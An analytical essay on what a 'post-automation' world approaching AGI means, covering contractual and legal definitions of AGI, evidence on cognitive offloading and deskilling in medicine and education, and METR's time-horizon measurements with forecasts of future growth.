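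The comparison between AGI and the Bay Area is weaker in one respect, because the Bay Area is a single place and an AI's abilities can be uneven. An AI can be past the human level in mathematics and well short of it at managing a project for a month, so there may never be a time when it is simply close to AGI. This is a better objection to the idea of AGI than the lack of a sharp border. It does little to weaken the idea of a post-automation world, which needs only a measure of progress, but it is a much bigger problem for anyone who needs a date for AGI.

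### Contracts and laws

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the only public definition of AGI the two companies had was the one in OpenAI's charter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's wording was too loose to determine when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a different test, under which AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors could claim. By that standard, a narrow product could count as AGI if it earned enough.

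In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue both depended on the panel's verdict, so OpenAI had a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. The agreement didn't explain how the experts should decide whether a system was AGI.

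On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", as Microsoft put it. OpenAI (2026) welcomed the greater predictability of the new terms, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. By the time Brockman said in September that he thought AGI was here, the payments no longer depended on the panel's verdict.

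On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports his earlier complaint that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, but the order gives the new term the existing legal meaning of artificial intelligence. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it would include spam filters.

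The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the State Department's and the Energy Department's websites, and California's governor had ordered his state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The confusion could affect legislation, since Senator Bernie Sanders had just called on Congress to ban superintelligence. If the ban used the word as the order does, it would cover ordinary software such as spam filters as well as the AI far beyond human ability that researchers mean by the term.

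### Approaching without arriving

A world only has to be approaching AGI to count as post-automation, and the definition sets no date for AGI's arrival, so the claim that we live in such a world is hard to refute. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, a believer can say that the world is still approaching it. They can treat any better test score as progress and a year without one as a pause.

An AI could also improve every year without ever reaching AGI. Suppose it scores 57 per cent on a test where 100 means AGI, gains ten points in the next year, and in each later year gains half as much as in the year before. Its score rises every year but never reaches 77.

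Sceptics can also protect their position by raising the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people change what counts as "real intelligence" whenever a machine achieves it. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test in 2025, and hardly anyone noticed. Raising the standard can be reasonable if the old test proved too easy, but someone who raises it every time is no longer making a claim that evidence could count against.

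The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, deals with this by replacing the single destination with a series of waypoints. Todd gives their definitions:

| Waypoint | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI company's entire software engineering staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fully automate AI research and development |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the company's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median one |
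| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | At least match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The early milestones are much easier to check than AGI. A company's claim to have an Automated Coder is false if it still needs its software engineers. Todd suggests that a company has automated AI research if progress would slow more when it stopped using the AI than when it fired all its human researchers. When he wrote in early 2026, AI had reached none of these milestones.

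The later ones have some of the same problems. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" is about as vague as the phrases in the definitions of AGI, and "twice the margin" requires a scale for measuring margins. If the median researcher scored 100 and the best scored 130, a Superintelligent AI Researcher would need to score 190, but no agreed test of research ability produces such numbers.

The choice of waypoints also reflects the view that AI will first take over the work of improving AI. Todd accepts that someone who expects progress to come mainly from growing revenue and computing power should pick others. One of his own alternatives, AI that can do most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled person would charge, is closer to the idea of a post-automation world. Researchers could list the tasks involved, such as reading contracts, matching invoices and drafting working papers,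 and check every year what share of them AI can do at that price. If the share stopped rising for several years while it was still small, it would be wrong to say that the world was approaching AGI.

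## What it means to hand cognitive functions to AI systems

A yearly check of how much remote work AI can do at a competitive price would show whether the world was approaching AGI, but not whether people had handed their thinking to AI, which is the other half of the definition of a post-automation world. "Outsourcing", a common word for this handover, can mean that a firm gives AI a task it used to give a worker, that a person uses AI to save herself some thinking, or that an institution lets AI make a decision. These often happen together, but people would lose different things in each case if the AI stopped working.

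### Tasks, thinking and decisions

In Swedish breast screening, AI has taken over part of the work of reading X-rays. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support cut this work by 44 per cent, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If clinics working this way lost the AI, they would have nearly 80 per cent more reading to do. Their radiologists would still know how to do it, but there might be too few of them, and training more takes years.

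In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Some clinics offload part of the searching to software that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, and she can finish the examination if the software fails. The worry is that she will then search less well than she did before she started using it.

Sánchez also describes AI that makes decisions. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, a system checked for eye damage caused by the disease without a specialist reviewing its results. It caught 87 per cent of the people who had the condition and correctly cleared 91 per cent of those who didn't. A clinic that relies on such a system lets it decide who sees a specialist. If the system fails, a clinic without an eye specialist can't make that decision. Responsibility is a problem even when the system works. Sánchez thinks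 it becomes spread among the developer, the clinic and the user, whereas a named doctor is responsible for their own decisions.

An organisation can also lose understanding that no member had alone. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites Storey, who uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a software team's shared understanding of its system. A team that lets AI write its code could keep every programmer and still end up with nobody who can explain how the parts fit together.

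Offloading can turn into delegation without anybody choosing it. Sánchez reports that wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors who had been trained in how such models work. A doctor who accepts every recommendation, or an audit partner who signs whatever the AI drafts, keeps the formal power to decide, but in practice the AI's output determines the outcome. A post-automation world requires people to hand over most cognitive work. They could do this and still make the important decisions, but their signatures are weak evidence that they have.

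### Otto's notebook

Psychologists were studying cognitive offloading well before chatbots. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change a task so that it demands less thinking, such as tilting one's head to read a crooked sign or setting a reminder on a phone. They argue that people decide when to offload partly by judging their own abilities, which they often misjudge. People can also misjudge how AI affects their learning. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024) describes an experiment in which Turkish pupils who practised mathematics with ChatGPT scored 17 per cent worse on a later test than pupils who practised without it. In surveys, the pupils who had used ChatGPT said they didn't think it had made them learn less.

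Most offloading is harmless, and some philosophers think that a person's tools can be part of her thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. On this view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

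Clark and Chalmers don't think every tool qualifies as part of a person's thinking. Otto always has his notebook with him, can find things in it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, although Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this condition was necessary. Critics such as Adams and Aizawa reply that a close connection to somebody's thinking doesn't make an object part of it.

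Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about the notebook, a chatbot fits their conditions less well. It is nearly always at hand, but Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote it, whereas a chatbot gives him conclusions he never reached. If he trusted those without checking, he would repeat its mistakes. If he did check them, he would be treating it more as an adviser than as a memory. The chatbot does the notebook's job when he asks for the museum's address, but when he asks which exhibition he would enjoy, it takes over a judgement he could have made himself.

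Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, proposes stricter conditions under which AI could become part of someone's thinking. The AI must learn how a particular person makes decisions, and she must adapt to it, over at least six months. It must also perform the mental function about as well as she does, including in new situations, and act within her daily activity. A spell-checker doesn't qualify because, although most people adapt to it, it doesn't adapt to them in this way. To distinguish this kind of integration from a loss of skill, Zhao would test the person and the AI together. The function has moved if the pair does at least as well as she once did alone, but she has lost it if the pair gets worse at unfamiliar problems.

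This test is too easy to pass, because even someone who could do nothing without her AI would pass if she did well with it. Otto also depends on his notebook, but he had already lost his memory when he started using it, whereas an auditor who stops reading contracts gives up an ability she had. Calling the AI part of her mind also makes the dependence more serious, since taking it away would be closer to injuring her than to confiscating a tool.

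Ownership matters too. Zhao describes firms that turn an employee's conversations and decision records into an AI agent, which then answers colleagues on her behalf. While she works there, the agent may extend her thinking somewhat as Otto's notebook extends his. After she leaves, the firm keeps the agent as her replacement.

### Measuring what AI adds and what people lose

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, classifies technologies by what they do to human thinking. Enhancement gives people new or better skills, as when someone learns to calculate on an abacus. Replacement leaves their skills unchanged, as when an adult who knows arithmetic uses a calculator. Displacement destroys skills or stops people acquiring them. Guest's example is a child who uses a calculator before learning to add. Guest counts all of these as AI because in each case a machine seems to take over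 some human thinking.

The categories describe a relationship between a person and a tool, so the same calculator can belong in two of them. Guest isn't entirely consistent about where the adult's calculator belongs, and at one point calls it probable enhancement. The classification also depends on the period of time considered. Guest uses the electronic computer as an example of displacement because it ended the work of the human computers at NASA. That is a fair description of what happened to the occupation, but Dorothy Vaughan, one of the women in Guest's photograph, later learned programming and taught it to her colleagues.

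Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, try to put numbers on a similar distinction. They call it amplification when a person and an AI together do better than either could alone and the person's own ability survives. They use "delegation" more narrowly than most people do, for reliance that wears this ability away. Their main index is:

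index = (T − B) ÷ B

The index is (T − B) ÷ B, where T is the score of the person and the AI working together and B is the better of their two scores working alone. In the paper's example, an engineer finds the cause of a fault 70 per cent of the time, an AI finds it 80 per cent of the time, and together they find it 92 per cent of the time. The index is then (0.92 − 0.80) ÷ 0.80, or 0.15, so the pair does 15 per cent better than the AI alone.

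The index can stay good while a person loses skill, so Di Santi and Florida also measure drift, the yearly change in what the person can do with the AI switched off. Suppose that after two years the engineer finds only 60 per cent of faults by herself. Her drift is minus 5 percentage points a year, but if she and the AI together still find 92 per cent, the index is still 0.15, and her employer would not notice her loss of skill until the AI failed.

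The index also falls when the AI gets better, even if the person's skill doesn't change. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76 per cent on diagnostic problems with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The index for the doctors and GPT-4 is (0.76 − 0.92) ÷ 0.92, or about −0.17. The doctors hadn't lost any skill, but they had made poor use of the model. If an AI scored 99 per cent alone, no partner could raise the index above about 0.01. In a world approaching AGI, the index would therefore be close to zero or below it for most cognitive tasks, and drift would be more useful.

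Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only on 1,000 simulated workers. They assumed that a worker learns about fifty times more slowly with AI than alone, so, as they acknowledge, the simulation doesn't measure how fast real people lose skills. The results suggest that protecting people's skills isn't enough to produce amplification, because the index became positive only when they changed the model so that a worker's skill could improve the joint result.

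### Doctors with the software switched off

Colonoscopy is one of the few jobs in which researchers have measured something like drift. Doctors routinely record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

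That is a large fall, though the margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study doesn't prove that the software caused it, because there was no comparison group of doctors without the software, and the patients before and after differed somewhat. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

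Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the less experienced doctors were about as good after AI as before it.

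Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Perhaps doctors who are used to the software look less carefully on days without it but recover once they stop using it altogether, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill.

A less reassuring explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software. They found no more growths with it than without it, so they may have had no benefit to lose. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning, and about seventeen months of practice between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught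 with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but their study covered only six doctors. The evidence so far shows that doctors' unaided performance can fall while they use AI, but not whether the fall lasts.

### Essays, grades and exams

The most famous study of AI and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), had only 54 participants. It recorded their brain activity while they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's use of AI, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of these effects persisted when they later wrote without help.

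Only 18 people took part in that last session, and some of them had switched the other way, from no tool to ChatGPT. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative reading of its results. Weak brain activity is also to be expected when someone has handed over most of a task. The study shows that people think less about an essay when ChatGPT helps write it, but it can't show that they become worse writers.

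Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) had a much larger sample in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland would have an AI study assistant in their classes in autumn 2025. Playtech's Romanian news report *AI la facultate* gives the main figures. Among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those in classes with the assistant got final grades 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Among all 2,379 students, the gap was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant.

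Fewer than 15 per cent of the students with access ever used the assistant. If the same share used it in the courses compared and accounted for the whole gap of 4.12 points, each of them would have lost an implausible 28 points or so. Access probably changed something else, or chance exaggerated the gap. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that classes with the assistant used the online course materials less and may have gone to office hours less. Students in both groups could also use ChatGPT. The trial is decent evidence that giving students an assistant, even one that draws on instructor-chosen materials, doesn't by itself raise grades, but it is weak evidence about how using one affects a student's ability.

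Final grades are a doubtful measure of ability because students do some of the work at home, where AI can do it for them. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites research at a large American university where the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points. The researcher attributed the rise to AI replacing effort on unsupervised work. A supervised exam is a better test because students can't use AI during it.

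Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, used exams of this kind, and their results are the best evidence that AI can support thinking. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as coaches that ask questions, practice tutors and simulated business clients. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term. The trial involved 7,200 students, though the exam results come from fewer. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in classes that had the tools than in the others, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile.

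The true effect could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59, and nearly all the classes taught applied science, technology or mathematics. Li and colleagues also left out classes whose exams weren't secure against AI, which was sensible, but they hadn't planned to do so in advance. They couldn't tell which designs worked, but they note that most instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. By contrast, nearly three quarters of the requests to Maryland's assistant were for answers, explanations or solutions.

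Other experiments also suggest that a tool's design affects how much students learn. In the Turkish school experiment, a third group used a version of ChatGPT that gave hints but not answers. They did far better than the unaided pupils during practice and equally well on the test, so the hints removed the harm but did not improve learning. At Harvard, 194 physics students each took one lesson from a tutor bot built for the course and one in a classroom. Playtech reports median scores of 4.5 after the bot's lesson and 3.5 after the class, on tests taken soon afterwards. Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025) quotes Greg Kestin, who built the bot, as warning that students who are simply given ChatGPT for homework often do worse because they use it "to think for them". *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an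 American graduate school entrance exam.

When one person hands a task to AI, the effects can fall on someone else. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in which researchers randomly gave some of 193 Turkish teachers an AI assistant, which they mostly used to write notes, assignments and exams. Pupils' average achievement didn't change. But among teachers whose pupils already had lower marks, pupils did worse on standardised exams if their teacher had the assistant. The researchers suspect that weaker teachers used the AI's material unchanged, while stronger ones treated it as a draft.

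### The dispute over who decides

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI decide for them. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will hand decision-making power to such systems and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

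In response, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished an AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, from one that governs society. Axios stood by its report. The views of some employees aren't company policy. All three companies compete for the same customers and staff, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what any of them would do.

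A serious argument supports the view that Axios attributed to the employees. In the trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than doctors who could consult it. If that held for real patients, requiring a doctor to make the final decision would lead to avoidable deaths, and similar arguments would apply to courts and ministries once AI outperformed people there. The counterargument is that many public decisions have no correct answer to score against. For example, a better forecast of a tax's effects doesn't settle who ought to pay it.

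Amodei's distinction works well for self-driving cars. The car makes decisions that lives depend on, but its passenger chose the destination, a legislature made the traffic laws, and the authorities can order the car off the road. The distinction works less well for decisions that build on one another. An AI that picks which diabetic patients see a specialist is completing a task. If it also set the threshold for referral, divided the budget between eye clinics and cancer wards, and judged whether the results were good enough, each step might still look like a task, but officials would have handed over a good part of health policy.

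The two cases differ in whether people still set the aims and can take the decision back. Taking it back requires skill as well as legal power. Valentina Ponomareva, who trained as a Soviet cosmonaut, made this point about spacecraft in a passage that Guest quotes. No automatic system is completely reliable, so people will sometimes have to act when it fails, but a cosmonaut who has only ever watched the instruments probably won't choose the right procedure. Similarly, a health minister could have every legal right to overrule the AI but be unable to do so because nobody in her department knew how to draw up a budget without it.

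## The argument from exponential progress

How much thinking people can hand over depends on how much AI becomes able to do. The most influential reason for expecting it to approach AGI soon is a chart on which the ability of AI systems doubles every few months. The argument that people draw from the chart has four premises:

1. A measure of AI ability has grown exponentially, which means that it doubles in equal stretches of time.
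2. The growth will continue.
3. The measure tracks cognitive work in general.
4. Enough of it amounts to AGI.

The chart comes from METR, a small non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies compete over their scores on the chart, and investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or ending.

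### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds and others more than a working day. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

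Next, the AI attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has this form:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, T is the length of the task, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, p is one half, so H is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which p is 0.8. The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that late-2025 model a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes.

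A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length and is not 50% on each one. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also counts only work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, an AI wouldn't need a 1,000-hour horizon to take over most of a 1,000-hour audit made up of twenty separate tasks.

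### Has the measure grown exponentially?

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's 50 per cent horizons:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between the first and last rows, doubling about every 4.7 months. Growth used to be slower. METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR (2026) found a similar long-run figure of 196 days in January 2026, using a larger set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress on several measures sped up in 2024, when companies began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering.

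In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, and others that are more open-ended and call for judgement. The growth continued on the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

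Kinniment and colleagues add in their paper's full title that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR then had, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Long tasks are also expensive to time, and in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

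These problems affect the horizons more than the rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If METR doubled its estimate of every task's length, the whole trend line would shift upwards but its slope would stay the same. One untested possibility is that stronger programmers did the harder tasks, which could make the slope wrong too.

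Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to the word "exponentially". Nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how many times better.

The shape of progress depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The index has risen steadily for years, and the writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that each rise of about five points has gone with a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The same models have therefore improved linearly on the index and exponentially on the horizon. A third measure is how well a model predicts text after its first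 stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's models barely changed on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved sharply.

Lewis's objection is compatible with the claim that the time horizon doubles every few months, because that claim is about hours. But the objection means that a doubling of the horizon doesn't show that AI has become twice as intelligent. A separate argument is needed to establish whether a longer horizon brings AGI closer.

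### Will the growth continue?

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t ÷ d)

If the horizon starts at H0 and doubles every d months, it reaches a length H after d × log2(H ÷ H0) months, where log2(H ÷ H0) is the number of doublings. Growing from 12 hours, the horizon in February 2026, to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That is about 14 months if d is 3.6, which gives April 2027, or about 27 months if d is seven, which gives spring 2028.

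The 80 per cent horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Reaching 167 hours, a month's work, would take another 5.8 doublings, or about 21 months at the faster rate and 41 at the slower one. AI that finishes a month's work four times out of five would therefore arrive around the start of 2028 at the faster rate, or in 2029 at the slower one.

So far the faster rate fits better. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February, it gives 46 hours for September, when OpenAI released Astra, while the slower rate gives 24. A working week is about 40 hours. The comparison is loose because the February figure is so uncertain. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach a working month 18 months after February if it started at 5 hours, but only 5 months after if it started at 66 hours.

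The formula can't show that the doubling will go on. Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs faster and faster, then slows and levels off. A common version, with a ceiling of L hours, is:

S(t) = L ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H0 − 1) × 2^(−t ÷ d))

Early on, when the horizon is far below the ceiling, the term after the first plus sign is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes little and leaves almost exactly the exponential formula. In the table, both curves start at 12 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 200 hours.

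| Months | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 3.6 | 24 | 23 |
| 7.2 | 48 | 41 |
| 10.8 | 96 | 68 |
| 14.4 | 192 | 101 |
| 21.6 | 768 | 161 |

After seven months the curves are only seven hours apart, far too close for METR's measurements to separate them. On this S-curve, AI would need about 23 months to reach tasks that take a person a working month, and with a ceiling of 100 hours it never would. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It has seen no sign of slowing, and without one, tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate the ceiling, but it isn't evidence that progress has no ceiling.

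Exponential growth can last a long time. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling, and the trend held for more than 50 years. A ceiling on AI's time horizon might be just as distant. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, and those increases may not continue. AI that speeds up its own development could compensate if they don't.

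People who expected the trend to hold have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

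Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94 per cent by September. Most forecasters expected the 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so eight months earlier. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of them.

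Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also expected too little growth from low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent should be followed later by a rise from 10 to 20, but he was expecting something more like 10 to 12. Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, made a similar error despite working at METR. Her median forecast for the 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By November the horizon was already about a working week.

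This record is good evidence against assuming that the trend is about to break, because people who assumed so were wrong. It is weaker evidence about the next doubling. Most of the misses came from the acceleration of 2024, so they are closer to one shared mistake than to dozens of independent ones. Todd says he had corrected his errors by the end of 2025, and someone who has already raised a forecast has no reason to raise it again for the same mistake. Progress along an S-curve would also have exceeded the cautious forecasts until it began to slow.

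Most of the forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They underestimated its performance on tests much more than its effect on the economy.

### Does the measure track cognitive work in general?

METR doesn't claim that its time horizons for software apply to all work. Its tasks come mainly from software, and although it found similar exponential trends in other fields, the horizons there were different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a kind of work had a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's and the same doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be about ten doublings, or three years, behind.

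The more serious possibility is that some work doesn't follow the trend. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best when a computer can check the answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. In an audit, a program can check whether depreciation was calculated correctly, but it may take years to learn whether the finance director's explanation was honest.

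METR's November update included work of the second kind. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's new tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but he thought researchers needed to do much more work on such tasks.

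A score of zero doesn't show how fast models are improving. Ho and colleagues point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero on a hard test, so AI could be close to designing a useful evaluation or nowhere near it. These results show that the working-week time horizon doesn't extend to tasks that need judgement, but they don't rule out models managing such tasks later.

Naam's objection goes further because it concerns software work itself. In November 2026 he compared the benchmark trend with how AI agents perform on real tasks given to them by staff at AI companies. By his calculation, agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert the Epoch index into METR's terms give horizons of roughly six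 hours, 41 times as long as Google's, and nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

A 33-fold gap wouldn't refute the argument by itself. It amounts to about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam accepts that exponential growth makes up for such gaps. His case therefore depends on his other claim, that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied. Google's figure covers a single period, so it can't show a growth rate.

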